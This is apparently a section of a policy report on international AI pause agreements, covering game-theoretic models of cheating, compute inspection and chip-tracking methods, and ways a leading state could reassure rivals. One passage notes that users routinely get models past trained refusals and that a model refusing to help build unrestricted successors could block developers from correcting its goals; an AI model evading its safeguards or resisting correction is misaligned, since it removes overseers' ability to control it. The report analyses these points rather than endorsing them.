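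Restricting both states' hardware would have a larger effect. The response window shrinks only because research capacity grows during the pause. If neither state could add chips, the window would stay the same length, and month 24 would be as safe as month 0. This is a good reason to combine a pause in training with a freeze on compute, even though a freeze would also preserve the leader's larger stock. Slowing the growth of compute would also help, while faster growth would make cooperation end sooner. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would stop being the better choice at month 10.9. Doubling every six months, as in the main example, means fourfold annual growth, which is slightly faster than the world's stock has grown recently.

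### How much to trust the dates

Most of the numbers behind these dates are assumptions. Gan says there is no evidence on which to base the values of survival and control, and chose the costs and catastrophe risks in the payoff table as illustrations. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 81 per cent share for diffusion is calculated from those two figures, not measured. The six-month lag is, however, consistent with the three to eight months by which Chinese models trail American ones.

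Another weak point is Gan's assumption that, throughout the pause, the follower would have 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that time also shrinks as chips accumulate, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 12.4.

A follower's breakout also matters only if a temporary lead is valuable. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader's frozen models if the leader waits the full three years. But the leader then resumes work on schedule and is still the first to reach AI better than the top human experts. To benefit, the follower would have to use its lead, for example to launch a cyberattack, before the leader recovered.

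The benefit of a mutual pause depends on whether the first state to finish the race can stop the other's dangerous project. If it can, a 24-month pause reduces the overall risk of catastrophe to 7 per cent. If both projects run to completion, the risk is 79 per cent.

More danger does not always make the agreement stronger, although it does in Aarne and Petrie's inequality. In one version, the payoff table uses the simulation's risks of 80 per cent for a race and 2.3 per cent for a 36-month pause. For the first six months, the leader would rather tolerate cheating than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research gradually makes racing less dangerous, and cooperation is the better choice from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the race carries a risk of only 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but the agreement brings so little benefit that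 cooperation is the better choice for only a few days.

The model also leaves out false alarms, renegotiation and the secrets that inspections might reveal. Its most believable result is that continued growth in compute shortens the time available to respond. Its estimates of that time in months are much less certain.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a long agreement is Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The announcement, *AI 2040*, describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, let AI improve under a shared ceiling, and pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts. They resume in 2040, which delays superintelligence by about ten years.

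A five-year pause is far longer than Gan's main example could support. On the same assumptions, a follower using all its chips at month 60 would catch up in about 1.1 months, and deterring it would take more than six times what either state gained from cooperating. Plan A would also let other companies and countries catch up with the leader. If two states were equal, either could by month 60 make what was once a year's progress in about 16 days. These comparisons are rough because Plan A's pause comes at a later stage of AI development than the one Gan models. Still, the gap is too large for cheaper monitoring alone to close easily.

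Plan A aims to make complying more attractive than cheating by preventing either country from using most of its chips in secret. Both countries would move nearly all their chips to data centres open to the other's auditors, and inspectors at chip factories would make sure new chips went there too. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, reports an estimate in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A secret project using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

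Gan's equations give a similar answer. In them, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so 1.5 per cent of the chips provide about 12 per cent of the speed. If a cheat hid that share, never added to it and used every hidden chip for research, it would need a little over eight years to make the progress that all the chips could make in the first year of a race. If it used only half of them for research, as Gan assumes, it would need nearly 12 years. But with 10 per cent of the chips hidden, it would need less than five years even if it used only half of those for research, so it could finish before the pause ended. Plan A therefore depends heavily on the initial count of chips.

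An open collapse of the agreement would be more dangerous than a small secret project. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that states could then race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they signed. In that case, Plan A would have the states destroy data centres built after the deal. Each country might hold remote kill switches for the other's new chips. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland.

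Destroying the new chips would restore much of the response window the states had lost. But a government would need great confidence in the system before giving its rival a kill switch, and a state with hidden chips would lose less if both sides used their kill switches. An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A details how to make compute visible and destructible but has almost nothing on how the parties would make decisions. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether a disputed inspection meant the deal had failed.

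China has a fairly clear reason to join. Astral Codex Ten argues that an enforced tie would benefit it because it is losing the race. The American choice is less clear. Kokotajlo puts the risk of a total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even under Plan A, so in Aarne and Petrie's terms the agreement is worth 0.85 instead of 1. A leading state with an 80 per cent chance of winning would then sign only if it put the risk of catastrophe from racing above about 29 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks that losing control of AI is more likely than not in a race, so on his estimate the United States should sign. A president who put the risk at 10 per cent would have little reason to sign.

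The balance could also shift while both sides complied. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. Plan A would limit AI-driven growth to prevent this, which would add more rules to monitor. Alexander also warns against letting the deal run too long. The New START treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026, three years after its suspension, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5 to 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours.

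### When catastrophe is worse than losing

Aarne and Petrie treat defeat and catastrophe as equally bad. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for catastrophe being much worse than defeat, and find that a moratorium on superintelligence could then be in each state's own interest.

In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses puts safety first and causes none, but it can still win eventually. A safe victory is worth 1, and C is the cost of a catastrophe on the same scale. Suppose the loser gets nothing and the states are fairly sure what building superintelligence would take. Between equals, racing against a rival that pauses then raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues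 give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Equal states | Leader with an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Equal states always race if C is below about 1.6 and always pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those values, each would pause if it expected the other to. Inspections would then only need to assure each state that the other is pausing. In Gan's payoff table, by contrast, each state is tempted to cheat even when it is sure that the other is complying.

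When the states are unequal, the follower is more tempted to race. Aarne and Petrie find the opposite because the two models describe different agreements. Their agreement preserves the balance of power, so the leader gives up a probable victory. Under the moratorium, the leader will probably still win, and more safely, while the follower gives up its best chance of overtaking. A real agreement could fall anywhere between these two, depending on how much of its lead the leader kept.

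A pause is easier to agree on when victory is less decisive or when there is more uncertainty about how to build superintelligence. For example, if the loser kept 0.3 instead of nothing, equal states could agree to pause once C was above about 0.8.

The states in this model choose only once, and the model leaves out inspection, so it cannot show how long a moratorium would last. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. Their evidence includes open letters, new AI safety institutes and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This evidence, most of it from 2023 and 2024, is good evidence of concern. But it doesn't measure how much worse than defeat a government thinks a catastrophe would be, and the model's result depends on that.

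## How much cheating could inspectors detect, and whom would inspection expose?

Inspectors could probably keep track of the chips they know about, but they could not rule out a hidden data centre with tens of thousands more. Stricter inspection would make hiding chips harder, but it could also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement to a rival. Inspectors would spend most of their time at American data centres, because most of the chips are there, but they would probably search for undeclared chips more in China.

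### Known chips, new chips and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips a state has not declared. The eight proposals they compared concentrate on chips inspectors already know about.

Inspectors can monitor a known data centre by staying on site, installing cameras, measuring its electricity use and network traffic, and re-running a sample of the work the owner has declared. If they still have doubts, the owner can shut the data centre down, which inspectors can easily confirm.

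New chips pass through very few companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. China makes some AI chips itself, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that any state could secretly build a factory for leading AI chips in the next few years.

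These two tasks do not get much harder as the forbidden amount of compute shrinks, because inspectors can deal with each chip individually. Finding hidden chips does get harder, because a small site looks like an ordinary building and resembles many more other buildings. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide probably draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt.

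The table shows how a site's outward signs weaken as the site gets smaller. It also shows how long each site, running its chips at 40 per cent of peak speed, would need to repeat the estimated training runs of two 2025 models, Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Outward signs, without concealment | Kimi K2 Thinking run | Grok 4 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 28 hours | 5 months |
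| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 12 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 4 months | 40 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | None that stand out | 3 years | 400 years |

Satellites can reliably spot sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. This figure comes from one open study, in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state tried hard to hide a site, inspectors could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also using suppliers' records and inspecting suspect buildings, but expects these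 methods to struggle against a well-hidden site with strong security.

Public records could miss many hidden chips. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to look for the largest AI data centres, and found sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It traced far more chips, 15.7 million, to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

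Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. This is a loose upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, which would be that big only if one owner had gathered all the missing chips. A million chips is about 5 per cent of the world total, whereas the estimate behind Plan A is that inspectors would miss only 1.5 per cent of American and Chinese chips.

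### What a hidden site could do

In an open race, a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be a minor competitor, with about 6 per cent of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. It could repeat Grok 4's training run in five months, but leading models have improved since Grok 4, and the site would have few chips left for the experiments that produce better methods. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would be much further behind.

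Under a strict limit, the same sites would matter far more. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that a site with 10,000 H100s could exceed in three days. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, a site with 100,000 H100s could now train a model as good as Grok 4 in about five weeks. Instead of training a model, a hidden site could use a copy of a leading one to run many AI agents for hacking or research.

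A generous limit is easier to police than a near-total ban. If each side may keep millions of chips, inspectors could miss another 100,000 without the balance changing much. The same number could put a cheating state ahead if both sides have stopped training large models.

### Electricity records and random visits

Hidden chips still need electricity, which utilities may be able to detect. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Such a steady load is unusual, because most businesses use far less power at night. Among measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8 per cent had a load that steady. Utilities already look for smaller loads. Sacramento's utility has flagged customers using more than 3.8 kilowatts, and British Columbia's cut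 electricity theft by more than 80 per cent, partly by comparing the power sent down each line with the power its customers' meters recorded.

Parshall estimates that a site with about 20,000 H100s would draw 32 megawatts and could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations, twice the estimate for Grok 4, in two years. The two-year figure assumes less precise arithmetic, which runs at twice the rate in the table above. A site that large should be visible to satellites unless its owner conceals it well.

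Random visits could find smaller sites, but they work best against large violations. Suppose a cheat divides a run of 10²⁶ operations among 131 groups of 16 chips, and inspectors have a list of 235,000 places in the United States where such a group could be. About 2,650 visits a year would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one group within two years. A run a tenth as large would need only 13 groups, so the same chance would require about 24,000 visits a year. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 a year, so even this is conceivable. These numbers hold only if inspectors recognise every hidden group they visit.

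Whether a 95 per cent chance of detection is enough depends on what the cheat stands to gain. In Parshall's formula, cheating pays only if:

probability of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of detecting cheating, inspection deters a state unless the gain from cheating undetected is more than 19 times the penalty for being caught. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might think the gain was larger than that.

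All of this works only where inspectors can trust the electricity data, as they could if the American government were policing American companies. It would be much less reliable if the state itself were cheating, because it could alter its utilities' records. Similarly, Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### Testing a sample of chips

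Inspectors also have to make sure that nobody has tampered with the chips they do know about. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body could exhaustively test a random sample of finished security devices, perhaps one in 1,000, using methods that include detailed imaging of the hardware.

Suppose a state slips 1,000 altered chips into production. Each has a 0.999 chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.37. The testers therefore have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. In general, if they test a share p of all chips and n chips are altered:

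chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of detection is 95 per cent with 3,000 altered chips, but only about 10 per cent with 100. Sampling therefore protects well against secret large-scale training, which would take many altered chips, but poorly against theft, because a single altered chip might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the secure system. These figures hold only if testers recognise an altered chip when they examine one.

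Aarne and Petrie also suggest safeguards such as sending chips to randomly chosen testing centres and giving each buyer a random selection of chips. A state that had corrupted one batch could not then arrange to buy it all back.

### Why states refuse inspections

Inspectors could easily detect more cheating if states let them go everywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspectors would see too much. In their model, monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack or out-arm its rival. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. No agreement is possible when deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow.

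Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 war.

States with no violations to hide may also refuse inspections. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have shown how small its military stocks had become. The 1922 naval treaty avoided the problem because spies and newspapers could count battleships from outside the shipyards.

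The United States and the Soviet Union eventually accepted inspections in the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators had first proposed visits "anytime anywhere", but their government decided it could not give Soviet inspectors the same access. The final treaty limited where inspectors could go. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

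### Secrets inside data centres

How much an inspection exposes depends on what else is at the site. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 military technologies and found that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections partly because nuclear work is so separate from other work. A visit to a power reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. They call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable" because AI is not separate in this way.

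That conclusion is too pessimistic for limits on total compute. Vaynman and Volpe focus mainly on controls on military AI, which would require inspectors to tell military software from civilian. A ceiling on chips would cover both military and civilian uses, so inspectors could check it without reading any code. They would need to know much more to enforce a limit on how the chips are used.

| Check | What it can confirm | What else it may reveal |
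|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | How many chips are present | The building's layout and security |
| Cameras | Nobody has moved or altered the chips | Staff routines and new equipment |
| Re-running declared work | What the chips calculated | Models, data and training methods |
| Searching a suspect military site | No hidden chips in the places searched | Unrelated military secrets |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly to limit this exposure. More than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI, so a rule covering every medium or large data centre would send inspectors into buildings that hold classified government networks and no AI chips. But chip tracking works only if the initial count is nearly complete. Otherwise,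 inspectors will still want to enter suspect buildings, including military ones.

### Checks that reveal less

Engineers may be able to build an equivalent of the missile-factory sensor for data centres. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that sits on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and computes a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. The inspecting state receives only the hashes. It can later pick some at random and require the owner to supply the matching data to a separate secure facility. The facility checks whether the declared work produced that data and whether the work was allowed.

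The inspecting state could detect cheating by checking relatively few records. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were. Each side would use its own processors, and the owner could use a splitter in the optical cable to confirm that only hashes were leaving. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

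Their device would make it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the building, but it would not stop the work itself. It also needs guards or cameras to ensure that there is no other connection, and a checking facility that both sides trust. No such facility exists yet. Alternatively, AI chips could certify their own work from a protected area that even the owner can't read. Nvidia's H100 already has such an area, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that these areas need more research before regulators or treaty inspectors could rely on them.

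A cruder method would reveal less to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to anything outside it. The slow links could carry the text of a model's answers but not the huge volume of updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code.

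These methods could make it much safer to open a known data centre to inspection. They do not help inspectors find hidden ones, and they would not help a government that has to let foreigners into a military base to prove that the base contains no AI chips.

### Whose security chips?

Any device that reports on a rival's data centres could also be used to spy on them. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. China and the United States would each have good reason to worry about a security processor made by the other. Testing may not resolve these worries, because no single technique can give enough assurance that a chip is free of tampering by a highly capable adversary, according to a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others cited by Cankaya and colleagues.

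If rivals designed the hardware together, each could make the other justify every choice, which would make it harder to introduce a hidden weakness. They could also pair their processors and put one side's protective case inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost, which is small for an agreement of this importance. Or each side could build the cases for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. Having each side build the other's processors would not work, because a hidden flaw might let the designer restrict the other side's chips.

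Countries outside the two blocs could trust a duplicated design as long as they did not think the blocs were colluding. A country may find this less reassuring if it suspects the United States and China of using the agreement to keep everyone else behind.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that chips with strong enough built-in security were at least two years away. Security devices that could be fitted to existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce. An agreement reached in a crisis would therefore have to begin with human inspectors and cameras, which reveal more than secure hardware would.

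### The unequal burden

Inspectors would have more to see in the state with more chips. Scher and Thiergart imagine an American company developing AI that can do almost all remote work, while the United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war if development continues, and the two governments sign a "mostly one-directional agreement" that lets China verify that American AI is advancing slowly. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States. In return for its restraint, the United States avoids a possible nuclear war. It might also have to share the economic benefits or its previous generation of models.

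Today's shares of computing power would produce a similar imbalance. If inspectors examined one H100-equivalent in every 1,000, they would examine about 12,000 in the United States and 1,700 in China. Each leak would also tend to hurt the United States more, because Chinese developers have more to learn from American methods than American developers have to learn from Chinese ones. But being inspected can benefit a state that frightens its rivals. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear plants. They also saw that inspections could give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb.

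The search for hidden chips would probably put more pressure on China, because American negotiators would want to know where its smuggled chips are. Hidden chips would also make a larger difference to China's total, since another 100,000 H100-equivalents would increase its stock by about 6 per cent and the American stock by less than 1 per cent.

Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside. During the Cold War, American officials believed that their country's openness put it at a disadvantage, so they pressed for inspections, while the more closed Soviet Union resisted them. Compute could follow a similar pattern, because Chinese analysts can read American building permits and company reports, whereas outside estimates of China's compute are full of gaps. An agreement without inspections would therefore favour China, while one that gave inspectors equal access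 to both countries would require China to give up more secrecy than the United States.

Public information about American AI is still incomplete. Only a quarter of the chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a company are attributed to China, and American companies guard their algorithms closely. If the Chinese government accepted American permits and company reports as proof, it would still know little about classified projects.

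Attitudes to inspection can change quickly. In the mid-1980s, the Soviet leadership decided that its generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength, and dropped its long-standing opposition to them. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic political change, such as a new leader, can lead states that expect deception to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

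## Can a leading state reassure its rivals without giving up its lead?

A leading state can probably ease its rivals' fears without giving up its lead, but it can't remove those fears entirely. It could promise that its AI will never threaten other states' survival, and back the promise with penalties or technical restrictions. Rivals would still wonder whether the leader would keep its promise once it was strong enough to break it, which is the commitment problem again. Even so, a partly believable promise might prevent a war if rivals also doubt that the leader's AI will be decisive.

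### Two sovereignty guarantees

Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of sovereignty guarantee. The leader could promise not to develop technology that would defeat other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful non-nuclear forces that could attack them.

The nuclear promise works best for technologies everyone can foresee, such as missile defence, which the superpowers restricted by treaty in 1972. But much of the fear of advanced AI concerns technologies nobody has invented yet. A project to map fish stocks, for example, might produce a sensor that also finds submarines. Inspectors would not know what to look for, so they would have to watch the leader's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie think such monitoring could become less impractical if AI systems running on secure chips eventually do most of the research, but it would still be very intrusive.

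A promise about nuclear deterrents protects only states that have nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. A promise about non-nuclear forces would cover every state, but many weapons can be used for both attack and defence. Aarne and Petrie suggest training military drones to refuse offensive missions and using secure chips to prove this to rivals. They count this proposal among their most speculative ideas. Such a drone would have to judge, for instance, whether destroying a missile launcher inside enemy territory counts as defence.

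The leader would give up much less under either guarantee than under a limit on compute, because it could keep its chips and most of the economic benefits of its AI.

### Making a promise costly

Rivals learn little from a promise that a state could make whether or not it meant to keep it. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could demonstrate restraint, meaning that it would not threaten its rivals' survival even if its AI made that easy. One approach is to send costly signals, which either reveal a state's intentions or change its incentives. They classify these signals as Quek does in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), by when a state incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour affects that cost. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same classification to AI in 2023, and the two middle examples in the table are CSET's.

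| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Does it make attacking a rival more costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect rivals' sovereignty | Yes, through lost reputation |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Building facilities to test AI models | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to account for the chips in its data centres | No |
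| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Leaving valuable assets with a third party | Yes, through lost assets |

The last column matters most, as an example with made-up numbers for Patell and Guest's model shows. Suppose domination is worth 20 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and either would lose 5 in a preventive war. A restrained leader would pay up to 5 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 25, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. A rival therefore can't tell which kind of leader it faces from the leader's spending on reassurance. But a penalty of 20 or more that applied only if the leader attacked would restrain both kinds.

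In Quek's experiments, all four types of costly signal improved credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs improved it when the costs were low. These results are weak evidence about signals of restraint, because Quek's example of a reducible cost is about signalling a threat. A state that builds bomb shelters recovers some of the expense if it goes to war, so building them suggests that it is willing to fight.

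Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that reassuring rivals is generally harder than threatening them. As a state gains power, its threats become more believable but its promises become less so, because it may have behaved well only while it was weak. Friendly gestures also tend to leave a state more exposed, so even well-meaning governments hesitate to make them. If well-meaning governments make only small gestures, a hostile one can easily copy them.

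### Larger gains and changing intentions

Patell and Guest argue that one of the two main obstacles to a believable promise is that the gains from domination may exceed any penalty the leader could accept in advance. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefited. Other governments usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. A deposit that the leader would forfeit for breaking its promise could also become too small to deter it. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a deposit worth 5 per cent of national income today would be worth only half a per cent of it then.

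The other obstacle is that intentions can change. A new president might be more aggressive, or the same one might find domination more tempting once it was achievable. But Patell and Guest's model implies that a penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive leading state would also restrain one that became aggressive later. Changing intentions therefore matter most when the penalty is too small and rivals have to rely on the leading state's good intentions.

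### Removing the option to attack

A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both obstacles by making it extremely difficult or impossible for the leader to threaten its rivals' survival. The leader could build AI that lacked dangerous abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or AI that had them but refused to use them against other states, even on its operator's orders.

Nobody knows how to train a model to refuse reliably to design weapons. Users often get models to do things that developers trained them to refuse, and anyone who has a model's parameters can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. A model that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people then used in weapons. Rivals would also need to know that the leader had no secret AI systems, which is hard to verify because the leader could hide data centres.

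The guarantee would also have to carry over from one generation of AI to the next. Patell and Guest suggest that each model could refuse to help build a successor without the same restrictions. They also warn that this is dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct an AI's goals if those goals turn out to be wrong. A method for making a model's behaviour permanent could preserve bad principles as easily as respect for sovereignty.

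### Available and speculative measures

Most measures the United States could adopt soon are fairly weak, and the stronger ones depend on technology or political concessions that do not yet exist.

| Measure | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Available | Talk is cheap |
| Rules on sovereignty in the documents that define how models should behave | Available | Models do not always follow them, and the government could change them |
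| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Available | Officials leave or change their minds |
| More oversight by Congress of secret weapons and first strikes | Possible with new laws or policies | Exceptions for short or covert operations |
| Chips that block certain abilities | Perhaps several years away | General research can still lead to weapons |
| Assets held abroad | Speculative | The leader might seize them back |
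| Weapons that work only after an enemy attack | Speculative | Either side might deceive them |
| Automatic loss of key assets after a first strike | Speculative | A false alarm could be disastrous |

Diplomacy can show what a government wants now, and regular meetings can show whether that is changing. Mazarr also suggests that the United States visibly restrain its use of new AI capabilities, but concedes that the United States and its rival trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

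A more solid-sounding reassurance would be to write respect for other states' sovereignty into AI models, but the American government has resisted much narrower restrictions. Its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance has intensified debate about how law should constrain the government's use of AI, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust rules in American models if Washington treats a company that insists on such rules as a supply-chain risk.

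Legal controls on the use of force need careful wording. One bill, the War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it would not have covered an AI-run attack that took an hour and involved no soldiers. Presidents can also limit advance notice of a covert operation to eight leaders of Congress in extraordinary circumstances, and sometimes give none. Closing these gaps would make a surprise attack politically harder, though a president determined to attack could still ignore the law.

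Escrow, or holding assets abroad, looks the most practical of the speculative measures. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Unlike a cash deposit, the chips would be useful to the United States while they were held abroad, and they would probably become more valuable as AI improved. To avoid losing them, the United States would have to attack its rival and recover the chips at the same time.

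The threat of losing compute held in escrow might still not deter a leader from attacking. If a leader had seven times its rival's compute and kept half of its own abroad, it would still have 3.5 times as much as the rival after losing that half.

Among the other speculative ideas, a missile that switched itself off over a rival's territory would only need to detect its location. One that worked only in self-defence would have to recognise an attack and determine who struck first, and both sides would have reason to feed it false information. With either design, rivals would have to check that the leader was not also building ordinary missiles. Automatic penalties have a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a party reported a serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Extending that principle to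 a country's own weapons or AI systems would be a much larger concession.

### Compensating a follower

A leader could also make its lead more acceptable by sharing the benefits. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three approaches: sharing resources, access and profits. Sharing the resources needed to develop AI would narrow the lead, so a state that wanted to stay ahead would probably prefer to share access to its models or some of its profits.

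Compensation gives a rival more to lose by attacking. In the earlier example, the rival would lose 5 from a preventive war and 20 from being dominated, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 25 per cent. If peace also brought it benefits worth 3, which it would lose through either war or domination, the threshold would rise to (5 + 3) ÷ (20 + 3), or about 35 per cent. But to reassure a rival that thought domination 75 per cent likely, the benefits would have to be worth 40. Compensation can therefore reassure a moderately worried rival much more easily than one that thinks domination is likely.

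Karl Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour. Such rewards give the follower a reason to keep the peace, but the leader could stop them once it was dominant. A single reward that the leader can't take back avoids this danger, though the follower could accept it and attack anyway. The leader could combine the two by giving the follower a permanent copy of its current model on secure chips and promising the next one if relations stay peaceful.

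Mueller warns that sharing technology can also make a rival better able to attack. Access to American models would be a modest reward for China because its own models are only months behind. Russia would probably value access more.

### The conflict over timing

Leaders and followers want different guarantees. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer a sovereignty guarantee if they can make one credible. A follower that accepts it may have fallen far behind in technology and wealth by the time someone invents a new threat to its deterrent. It could still threaten to use its nuclear weapons, but its bargaining position would be weaker. It would do better to demand a balance-of-power guarantee while it still has military and economic leverage.

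That leverage can shrink quickly. In the earlier example of two states dividing a prize, the declining state could expect 4.8 from fighting at once but only 0.7 one period later. The leader gains by delaying negotiations until then, so the declining state may treat delay as a sign of bad intentions.

A limit on compute lasting a few years could help by preserving the follower's leverage while both states develop the inspections that a sovereignty guarantee requires. The leader would have to give up some of its expected gains, so it would probably agree only if it took the risk of war seriously. China is still close enough behind the United States to bargain for such a limit, and has little reason to accept a promise instead.

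### When partial reassurance is enough

Rival governments are likely to be far from certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and use it to dominate. If they were certain, they would be very hard to reassure. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it against the rival's survival. The danger the rival perceives is roughly the product of the probabilities it assigns to these three things.

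If the rival attacks only when that danger is above 25 per cent, and puts each of the first two probabilities at 50 per cent, it will not attack, whatever it thinks of American intentions. If it puts each at 80 per cent, the United States has to convince it that the chance of misuse is below 39 per cent. If it is certain of both, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. The reassurance also only has to last until the rival expects to catch up, which could be fairly soon if the gap stays at a few months.

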